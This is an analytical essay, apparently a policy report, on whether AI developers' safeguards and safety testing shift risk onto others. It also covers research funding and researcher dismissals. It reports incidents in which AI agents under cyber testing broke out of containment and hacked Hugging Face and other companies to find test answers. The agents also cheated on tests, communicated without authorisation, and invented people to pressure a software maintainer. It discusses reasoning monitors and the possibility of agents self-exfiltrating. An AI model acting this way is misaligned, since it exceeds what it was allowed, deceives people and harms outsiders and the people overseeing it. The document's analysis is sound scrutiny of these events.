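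The rate can be low even if every attacker switches models, if the second model helps them much less. Anthropic's report describes one such case. A researcher was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and the company's filters restricted the work to two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and substantially less help than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment fits what is known about the older models.

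Attackers' persistence is also indirect evidence. The operator of the chikungunya platform already had a competitor's model but still went to the trouble of returning to Claude. People rarely do that for something they can replace equally well, so the alternatives were probably worse for at least some of the work.

For simpler misuse, a blocked attacker may find another model just as good. Many models can write flirtatious messages or a plausible fake news story, so a fraudster loses little by switching. In several of its 2025 cyber cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the attackers abilities they could not have got from public sources. Such findings, which developers tend to present as reassuring, also imply that blocking those attackers took little away from them. The displacement rate is therefore likely to be lower for crimes that need more capable models.

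It could even exceed 100% for some attackers. A person who uses Claude or ChatGPT leaves records that the developer can study and pass to the authorities. If a refusal sends him to an open-weight model on his own computer, he may get less help, but the developer can't see his requests, and an attack that investigators would have interrupted may succeed. A developer could sometimes do more good by quietly monitoring an account than by refusing its requests, although it would then be letting a suspected criminal continue.

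Researchers could start to measure the rate if several developers pooled their records of banned accounts. When one developer introduced a new safeguard, the researchers could check whether similar misuse rose at the others in the following weeks. They would still miss anyone who had moved to an open-weight model, and the developers would need a lawful way to compare user records.

### How long the protection lasts

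The lag between the best closed models and the open-weight models that match them sets a rough time limit on what a safeguard can achieve. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months overall in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in July 2026 that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Once an open-weight model has caught up, a filter on the closed model protects only against people who don't know about the alternative, can't run it or don't want the trouble.

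The Hugging Face episode is an example of an expired limit. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026, and Forlini cites a report that it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. By July it could do the analysis that the commercial models had refused. For that task, the commercial models' safeguards no longer limited an attacker who could run GLM-5.2, but they still delayed the defenders somewhat.

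Both estimates of the lag are averages over tests, so the protection against a given attack may last longer or shorter than they suggest. It may last longer if a weapon-maker needs a specific ability that open-weight models acquire late, and because criminals take time to adopt a new model. But an attacker needs only a model good enough for his purpose, and an open-weight model that good may already exist when the closed model comes out.

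Developers may be able to lengthen the lag by preventing rivals from training on their models' answers. Anthropic says Alibaba, a Chinese competitor, copied Claude this way through more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic's research found that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities even when the exchanges hardly mention dangerous subjects, and Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

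### What delay and extra cost are worth

Delaying attackers by four months is valuable if the danger would otherwise have begun immediately. Suppose that unrestricted access to a new model would create a 1.2% chance each year that somebody uses it to cause a disaster. A four-month delay avoids about a 0.4% chance. If the disaster would kill a million people, the delay saves an expected 4,000 lives. Safeguards on the next, more capable model would save a similar number if they hold for as long.

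Extra cost also stops some attacks altogether. Anthropic argues that AI has made cybercrime cheaper without much changing the potential takings, so targets that were once not worth the effort now are. Safeguards can reverse some of this by raising costs. If a fraud brings in $1,000 and costs $900 to run, an extra $150 from switching to a less suitable model makes it unprofitable, and a rational criminal drops it. The same $150 would not deter a gang that expects to extort $1 million. Safeguards should therefore deter marginal attackers more than determined ones, which is a poor result if the determined ones do most of the damage.

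How much it helps to delay cyberattackers depends heavily on what defenders do with the time. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, and defenders who can use it repair 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After four months, when attackers get an open-weight model of similar ability, 41% of the systems are still vulnerable. If false refusals slow the repairs to 5% a month, 81% are still vulnerable, so the same four-month delay leaves attackers about twice as many systems they can break into.

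## Harm and work that safety testing causes for others

Filters burden people who ask a model for help, but tests of dangerous capabilities can also harm people who have never used the model, because testers usually run them with many of those filters off.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to find the most a model can do. If a filter stops the model from attacking a practice network, the tester learns that the filter worked, but not what a criminal could do after getting round it or stealing the model. Developers need to know that to decide how strong the filter must be. For this reason, OpenAI runs its cyber tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute had the developers'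 cyber filters switched off and also gave the models open internet access, to match what a capable human attacker would have.

Even a test like this can show only the minimum a model is capable of, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. A model that fails might only have needed more time, so testers have a reason to set hard tasks and allow long attempts. AISI has found that raising the computing limit changes the measured capability.

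Hard tasks and long attempts also make a test more dangerous. OpenAI says agents using a very large amount of reasoning drove its July 2026 incident. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other while breaking out.

What testers learn can protect everyone an attacker might target. If containment fails, though, the damage falls on whoever the model happens to reach.

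### Whom the 2026 tests harmed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real organizations or people. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its cases, which involved test environments run by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

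| Tester | Who was affected | Known effects | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and took credentials and some private data | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Account holders at four other services | Agents used two accounts to support the attack and read two others | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | A company with the same name as a test's fictional target | The model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Anthropic, in a later review |
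| Anthropic | A security company and the owners of other systems | Malicious software ran on 15 systems, and the model took the security company's credentials | Anthropic, in the same review |
| Anthropic | A third company | The model broke into an internet application | Anthropic, in the same review |
| AISI | An open-source maintainer and other people | Agents tried to deceive them, and AISI found no resulting harm | The maintainer, who refused the code, and AISI |

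OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which made work for them too. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents had scattered test code across its systems, and staff rebuilt a system whenever they couldn't tell whether code on it was dangerous. Most of the known burden was this extra work, and customers seem to have suffered little harm. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* says that the only customer-facing data compromised were five datasets containing test solutions.

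OpenAI did not at first realize that it was the attacker. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. It did not connect the attack to its own test until 20 July.

Neither of the two victim organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed an intrusion. The earliest incident dates from April and Anthropic notified the organizations on 27 July, so at least one of them may have gone about three months without knowing. Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. Other testers may have caused similar incidents that neither they nor the victims have found.

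Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in 12. The two rates aren't comparable, because AISI gave its agents open internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. The difference can't be due only to the model either, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI found and also caused one of Anthropic's three incidents.

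Some press coverage of the OpenAI case mixes safety testing with ordinary training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* correctly traces the agents' behaviour to more than two months before the breach, but the events OpenAI describes in May took place in training runs and other research. In one of them, agents used credentials they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face. Those events resulted from building models and would have happened without any safety tests.

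OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. The July test gave the model an opportunity to attack, but it probably didn't create the tendency to do so.

### What the victims received

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing and a complete record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A Russian news article, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), reports that Hugging Face's Clem Delangue told CNN the two companies were having "good talks". He wanted the computing to develop better cyber defences. He also said that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources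 nor the wish to fight the largest AI developers in court.

OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and admitted it to the trusted-access programme. Anthropic said it was working to repair the damage with the two organizations it had reached. Neither company's account mentions a payment, though they could have settled privately.

A lawsuit over the hack claims that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do and seeks a court order to stop them from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Such an order would protect future targets without compensating past ones. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability for autonomous agents among the unresolved questions.

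### What the testers changed

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during testing, it now requires a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

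Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It promised to monitor test records continuously and check its contractors more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training.

AISI now expects its testers to justify giving a model internet access. Previously, models had this access by default in its cyber ranges, the simulated networks it uses for these tests. AISI is also adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and remaining work, and on 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

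Suspending tests would also put the public at risk if the developer kept releasing models, because it would know less about what it was selling. OpenAI reduced this risk by also pausing some of its training.

### Work for the people who repair software

Safety projects also create work for outsiders when nothing goes wrong. Some developers use restricted models to search other people's software for flaws, so that its owners can fix them before attackers have equally capable models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is one such programme. For each reported flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, write a fix and get users to install it.

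A developer that finds flaws in another company's software can help fix them, as OpenAI did in one small case with JFrog, which makes the software OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet. The flaws came to light by accident, but OpenAI reported them privately, worked with JFrog to reproduce them and helped check the repairs. JFrog also has a commercial reason to fix a product it sells, while a volunteer who maintains a free program in their spare time may have no income from it and no colleagues to help.

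Suppose the volunteers on a software project can deal with 10 reports a week, but a developer's model sends them 30. After ten weeks, 200 reports are waiting. The flaws existed before the model found them, and every repair makes users safer. But if the volunteers can't quickly tell serious reports from trivial ones, a dangerous flaw they would once have repaired within days may go unrepaired for months. Users could then be worse off than if the developer had sent no reports.

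The developer can prevent much of this by sending fewer reports, checking them first and attaching a tested fix, or by paying maintainers for their time. The number of flaws fixed is therefore a better measure of such a programme than the number found.

AISI's incident burdened maintainers in a different way. The agent invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code. The attempt failed because the maintainer was careful, and AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. Maintainers who know this have to check strangers' contributions more closely, including those made in good faith.

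### Whether better containment was affordable

Defenders of these tests usually argue that untested models would do more harm. A developer that had never tested a model's hacking ability would be choosing safeguards for millions of users without knowing what those safeguards had to stop. This is a good argument for keeping the tests, but it doesn't excuse poor containment if the tester could have learned much the same from a safer test.

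Some of the missing precautions would have taken little effort. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning and ran them on many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, with hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that people had also missed warnings. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were misusing its internal systems during the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, although stopping it would have caused only some delay.

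Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have checked beforehand whether the test machines had internet access. It thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

Cutting off the internet would not have been enough on its own. AISI allowed internet access partly so that agents could download the tools they needed. OpenAI was more cautious. It gave its agents no direct access and supplied software through an internal service, but the agents found unknown flaws in that service and got out through it. Reliable containment therefore also needs a person or another program to monitor the test as it runs. OpenAI says its new controls have taken substantial engineering effort and delayed its research.

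Before the incidents, developers had too little reason to pay for monitoring their tests. Suppose monitoring a test costs $2 million and removes a 10% chance of an escape that would cost outsiders $50 million and the developer $10 million. The monitoring prevents $6 million in expected losses, but only $1 million of that would fall on the developer. A developer that considers only its own finances will therefore not buy the monitoring unless it has to compensate victims. This makes the lack of compensation a safety problem as well as unfair to the victims. OpenAI's own losses were large this time because it had to halt important training, so it has more reason to be careful even if it never pays Hugging Face.

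Testers can also learn some of what they need without putting outsiders at risk. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The same kind of behaviour had reached a real maintainer in July. Simulations are an obvious place to start, although they may miss things that only the open internet would reveal, and an agent that recognizes a simulation may behave differently.

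These tests support the critics' second premise, that developers' safety spending raises risks or burdens for others. Hugging Face had to rebuild systems because of a test OpenAI ran to measure a danger. But the testing itself created that risk, and more careful testing could have made it much smaller. The flaw reports add work for the people who receive them, and become a risk only when they overwhelm those people. AISI's incident is weaker evidence for the premise because a public body designed and ran that test, though the developers had supplied models without their usual filters.

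The incidents show that the developers spent too little on containing their tests. They don't establish that the added harm is large compared with the harm the tests prevent, because the known damage is modest, more is probably still undiscovered, and nobody can observe the attacks that better safeguards stopped. The remedy for poor containment is to spend more on safety and to make developers pay when a test harms somebody else.

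## Which research developers pay for and which goes short of money

A developer that doubled its safety budget could afford better-contained tests but might still leave some dangers unstudied, because companies choose research subjects partly by what the answers are worth to them. Findings that help the public can be worth very little to the company that paid for them, and sometimes hurt the company.

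### Why a useful study can be a bad investment

Imagine that a developer can choose among three studies. Each would cost $1 million and prevent $10 million of harm, but the developer's own returns differ:

- A study of how to stop chatbots from inventing facts brings in $3 million, because customers want accurate answers.
- A study of how to make any company's model follow instructions more reliably brings in $500,000. Rivals adopt the published method for free, so the developer gains little advantage over them.
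- A study of whether pupils who write with chatbots get worse at writing without them brings in nothing. If the answer is yes, schools cancel subscriptions and lawyers quote the study in court, which costs the developer another $2 million.

A developer that cared only about money would pay only for the study of invented facts. It would do the work on following instructions for a grant of a little over $500,000, but it would not study the pupils even for the full $1 million if it expected bad results and had to publish them.

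OpenAI makes a milder version of this point in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI thinks developers are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". On this view, developers leave some theory to universities because universities are at least as good at it. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't cover the study of the pupils. The developer is better placed than anyone to do that study because it has the chat records, but it also has the most reason to avoid doing it.

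### What five companies and six universities published

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in published work in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects.

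Many papers had authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper according to how many of its authors worked at each institution. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578.

In their safety papers, the companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing, mostly before a model's release. They gave less and less attention to bias, such as a model's unfair ranking of job applicants, and left most of that work to universities. Only 4% of all the companies' papers, about 67, dealt with high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance or harms such as misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect.

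But the figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6%. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety as a whole, 16% compared with 12% for universities. If commercial self-interest were the main reason for the shortage, universities should have done much better.

The 4% and 6% figures are also less precise than they look, because they come from a separate keyword search of all the papers on generative AI. The search counted a paper as medical if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. It would therefore include a paper on drafting hospital letters even if the paper ignored safety, and miss a paper on dangerous advice to patients if it used none of those words. The language model had classified only 26% of the medical matches and 18% of the finance matches as safety papers.

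The differences between subjects are more informative than the totals. The table divides each group's keyword matches by its total output.

| Subject of paper | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Matches classified as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 | 55% |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 | 26% |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 | 18% |
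| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 5.2 | 14.8 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.6 | 4.2 | 85% |
| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 3.9 | 4.5 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 | 94% |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation a third as often. This is consistent with self-interest, since customers notice wrong answers while misinformation mostly harms other people. The universities' lead in medicine fits less well, because companies that sell to hospitals have good reason to study medical errors. Universities often have their own hospitals, which may partly explain that lead. Apart from medicine and misinformation, the two groups are about level, with roughly 35 matches per 1,000 papers for companies and 32 for universities. Many of these comparisons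 rest on very few papers, however, including only eight from companies on misinformation.

None of the papers on behaviour, whether from companies or universities, covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

Like Finke's, these counts don't show what companies spend. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which developers plainly pay for. They left out system cards, the reports that accompany new models and describe some of the tests. Companies may also be publishing less of what they find. The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which Strauss and colleagues think may be holding research back for competitive reasons. So if a topic has few papers, companies may have done little research on it or kept the research private.

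Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. The commercial explanation supports the critics' first premise, that safety money goes mainly to risks that would hurt the developers themselves, while the philosophical one counts against it. A company that studies accuracy because its customers complain fits the premise, but a researcher who studies rogue AI because she fears for humanity does not, even though she may be neglecting chatbot addiction. The papers give the premise some support on accuracy and misinformation, but little elsewhere.

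### What researchers still overlooked in 2025

The most useful later count, in *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), is based on a search of the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned safety, but only ten concerned the effects of AI on people's thinking or mental health. Two of those dealt with addiction and none with deskilling, the loss of an ability through relying on a machine for it. *Brainrot* also reports a search of technical documents from 2022 to 2025 for seven families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, which found that the developers paid little attention to the same harms.

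Ten papers undercounts the research on these subjects, because psychologists and doctors rarely publish at AI conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard review studies published elsewhere that link heavy reliance on chatbots to weaker thinking. But the people who design and correct models do publish at these conferences, so the shortage of papers probably means that few of them are working on a remedy.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes, though they say the list relies heavily on their own impressions. Companies must obey existing laws, which cover hate speech but not deskilling, and they have commercial incentives. Some harms are easier to identify, some are easier to make progress on, and academics tend to follow the industry's interests.

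Two of these causes, ease of identification and ease of progress, would apply even if charities owned every developer. Anyone can recognize a violent answer from one exchange, but to show that a chatbot weakens pupils' writing, a researcher must follow many pupils for months and compare those who use it with those who don't. This difficulty may be why universities have neglected the subject too.

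### Where the outside money goes

Governments and philanthropists could fund the safety research that companies don't. Their spending is growing, but much of it goes to research on risks that developers already study.

Comparisons usually start with the bodies that test AI models for the British and American governments. Mint reports funding of about £66 million a year for the UK's AISI and $10 million for its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though both figures need some correction.

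The British figure is for the financial year 2025/26. The UK's science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, enough to maintain AISI's current operations. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026. If spread over the four years of the plan, that would raise AISI's funding to £90 million a year.

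The American figure comes from a spending agreement for fiscal 2026. Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI research at the standards agency NIST and "up to" $10 million of it for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) describes the $10 million simply as allocated. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) put CAISI's budget at $11 million and presented a request to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). At 2026 exchange rates, AISI's planned £60 million is about seven times CAISI's $11 million and nearly three times the requested $28 million.

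CAISI and AISI both concentrate on security. CAISI's request mentions cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists two sums in the British government's autumn package: £23 million for an AI Economics Institute and more than £415 million for AI security, including £120 million for AISI. It lists nothing for research on chatbot addiction, deskilling or bad advice.

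UK AISI set up the Alignment Project, which funds independent research on alignment. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the fund's total as £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI ($7.5 million by OpenAI's account). Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, governments and charities also support the fund. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and accepted 60, so the average grant is about £450,000.

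This is a large fund for independent alignment research, but it is small compared with the developers' costs. Anthropic spent an average of more than £27 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The fund also supports research on subjects close to the developers' own. One project designs an AI system that separates facts from opinions and explains its reasoning, another applies the economics of incentives to the control of AI, and a third tries to make training more predictable. These projects may all be worthwhile, but none would show whether a chatbot is harming a child.

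Philanthropy is larger than these public grants. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. It expects the total to pass $1 billion within a year, as Anthropic and OpenAI go public and their staff get rich. The range is wide and the estimate is one writer's, but individual grants are growing. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025.

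More money won't necessarily reach neglected subjects. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that AI safety has few organizations in Washington that can absorb donations from developers' staff, and that they use similar tactics. He is writing about political campaigning, but research has a similar problem, because a field with two papers a year on addiction has few experienced teams for a donor to choose from. Staff donors may also be slow to pay for research that could reduce the value of their own shares, although people worried enough about AI to give money away might not mind.

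A small grant can do a lot in a neglected field. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, the research group FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The charity's grants include $500,000 for FAR.AI's further work on manipulation and $200,000 for Apart Research. These figures come from a funder recommending its own grants, but they suggest that a company can act quickly on a harm once an outsider shows that it exists.

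In China, independent safety research has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk. Charities there received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and most of it went to causes the state approves of, such as health and education. A 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register or work through an approved Chinese partner. The largest safety programmes belong to state-backed institutes, some of which also build capable models. Chinese researchers therefore lack money mainly because of the rules on charity, which Western developers' safety spending did not create.

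### Whether hiring causes the shortage

The strongest argument that developers' safety spending displaces other research is that developers hire people who would otherwise study neglected harms. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, needs staff who understand developers' latest safety research. Elizabeth Barnes of METR says it therefore has to "compete with labs directly for talent".

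Higher pay can weaken independent research even if nobody leaves it. If competition raised the cost of a safety researcher from $200,000 to $400,000 a year, a $10 million grant would pay for 25 researchers for a year instead of 50, and donors would have to double their giving to keep all 50.

But developers also want many safety researchers to build more capable models. If a developer closed its safety team, some of the team would move to product work, and salaries would probably fall only a little. Strauss and colleagues also note that experts move between companies and universities in both directions.

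Developers' hiring has not shrunk safety research as a whole. At the conferences Chalkidis and Søgaard searched, the number of safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. Hiring could still have left a small field with almost no researchers, because a field with ten papers a year may depend on a few people. A developer that hired three of them to work on alignment could set the field back by years.

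Developers' research might also influence researchers who stay at universities. Strauss and colleagues found that, after adjusting for subject, the odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times as high for a company's paper as for an academic one. A doctoral student who wants citations may therefore choose a subject on which companies have already published methods and data. Chalkidis and Søgaard call this research capture. Developers' safety work displaces research on deskilling if the student would otherwise have studied that, but it adds a researcher to safety if she would otherwise have worked on faster image recognition.

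Publication records could help show whether developers' hiring displaces other research. Researchers could list the people who joined developers' safety teams, check what each had worked on before, and see whether the universities replaced them with someone in the same field. Nobody appears to have done this, so the effect remains plausible but unmeasured. The evidence that some research is neglected is much stronger.

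### Records that stay inside the company

Independent researchers need some data that money can't buy. Developers have the records of how people use their models, reports of what went wrong, training data, and their own test results. Outsiders often have to work from press reports of incidents or old collections of chats. Strauss and colleagues point out that even Clio, Anthropic's privacy-protecting tool for studying conversations, covered people who used Anthropic's app but not those who used Claude through another business's product.

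Lack of access to usage data hinders research on harms after release more than it hinders alignment research. A mathematician can work on a theory of alignment without seeing any chats, but a psychologist studying whether lonely people become dependent on a chatbot needs to see how the same people use it over time.

Developers' secrecy about users' chats is mostly not a result of safety spending. A company with no safety team would hold the same chats and have the same reasons to withhold them, including the risk of lawsuits, competition and users' privacy. Safety staff also create records of their own, such as lists of dangerous conversations. Keeping these lists from outsiders is neglect, but it doesn't shift risk onto them, because the lists wouldn't exist without the safety staff.

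Safeguards can also shift risk onto users when they obstruct research. A researcher testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may have to pose as a user in crisis. The developer's monitoring system could wrongly flag this as misuse and close the account. If the chatbot's faults then go unreported, the safeguard has left users at greater risk. How often this happens is unknown. Strauss and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who probe AI systems, and graded access to records. Verified academics would see limited samples, approved auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest.

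### What developers give away

Some developers' spending helps independent research. OpenAI has released its tests of monitorability, which measure how well people can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning. Any university or rival can use them without paying to develop its own.

The effect of OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project is unusually easy to estimate because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals. OpenAI says it had no influence on the selection and that its money let the fund support more of the projects already under review. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. Unless another donor had stepped in, those projects would have gone unfunded, so the grant added to alignment research rather than displacing it. Subjects outside alignment remained as short of money as before.

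Donated computing is harder to value. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for British biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Researchers can use credits for a great deal of analysis, but they can't pay a biologist's salary with them. The credits probably cost the developers less than their face value, and they tie the recipients to the donors' models.

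### Evaluators who need the companies' cooperation

The critics' third premise is that the people who bear the added risks or costs lack the means to cope. It is weak for alignment researchers in Britain and the United States, who have growing sources of money. It is stronger for researchers who study everyday harms, because they have little money and poor access to records. Well-funded evaluators are in between, because they can pay their staff but can't examine a developer's unreleased models without its permission.

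METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. This protects its independence, but it also means METR forgoes the donations expected from newly rich staff. It does use a significant number of free tokens to run the companies' models. AISI has a government budget, but it says its early access to models and its insight into developers' methods come from close collaboration.

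An evaluator in this position might soften its findings to keep its access, but the public record gives some reason to think METR has not. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission, though they could not have hidden this on a large scale from an active investigation. In August it published a detailed and embarrassing account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The reports can't show what an evaluator chose not to ask for, but outsiders would have learned much less if the developers had refused access, so even dependent evaluation was better than none.

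Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what the records mean. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes a post by Korbak, who says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company's only stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

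OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (AP, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In its full statement, OpenAI says its investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*), but it did not say publicly what the breach was. The researchers say they discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

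These accounts conflict over motive, but parts of both could be true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR can still tell it something he shouldn't. Without the details, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI punished a leak or candour. In either case, the dismissals may lead other employees to say less to evaluators, because people who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe.

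The three researchers also fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI says it remains committed to working with outside safety organizations and was finalizing contracts with assessors. It let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records for the Hugging Face investigation. If OpenAI gave outside investigators similar records after the next serious incident, and let its staff explain them, that would be good evidence against the researchers' fear.

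## When it is better for safety money to sit with a few developers

Independent researchers could use more money, but that alone doesn't justify giving them the developers' safety money. The critics' fourth premise is that the money could realistically be spent in another way that would reduce total harm. This depends largely on the danger, because some dangers require one developer to do excellent safety work, while others require every developer to do adequate work.

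### Best effort, weakest effort and the sum

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that people's efforts can combine in three ways to produce a public good, which benefits everybody whether or not they contributed. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three ways with a city under attack. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on the builders' combined work, the total effort determines how safe the city is. If the wall is only as good as its lowest point, the weakest effort does. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the best effort does.

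Suppose three developers have reached safety levels of 9, 3 and 2, and there is money for 3 more units.

| What counts | Now (9, 3, 2) | All to the first (12, 3, 2) | All to the last (9, 3, 5) | Shared by the last two (9, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | 9 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Weakest effort | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | 14 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

If safety depends on the weakest developer's effort, the critics are right that giving the money to the leader does no good. Giving it all to the last developer isn't ideal either, because the second developer then becomes the weakest. If safety depends on the best effort, moving money away from the leader wastes it. If it depends on the sum of all efforts, the split makes no difference here, though in practice the money should go wherever a unit of safety costs least.

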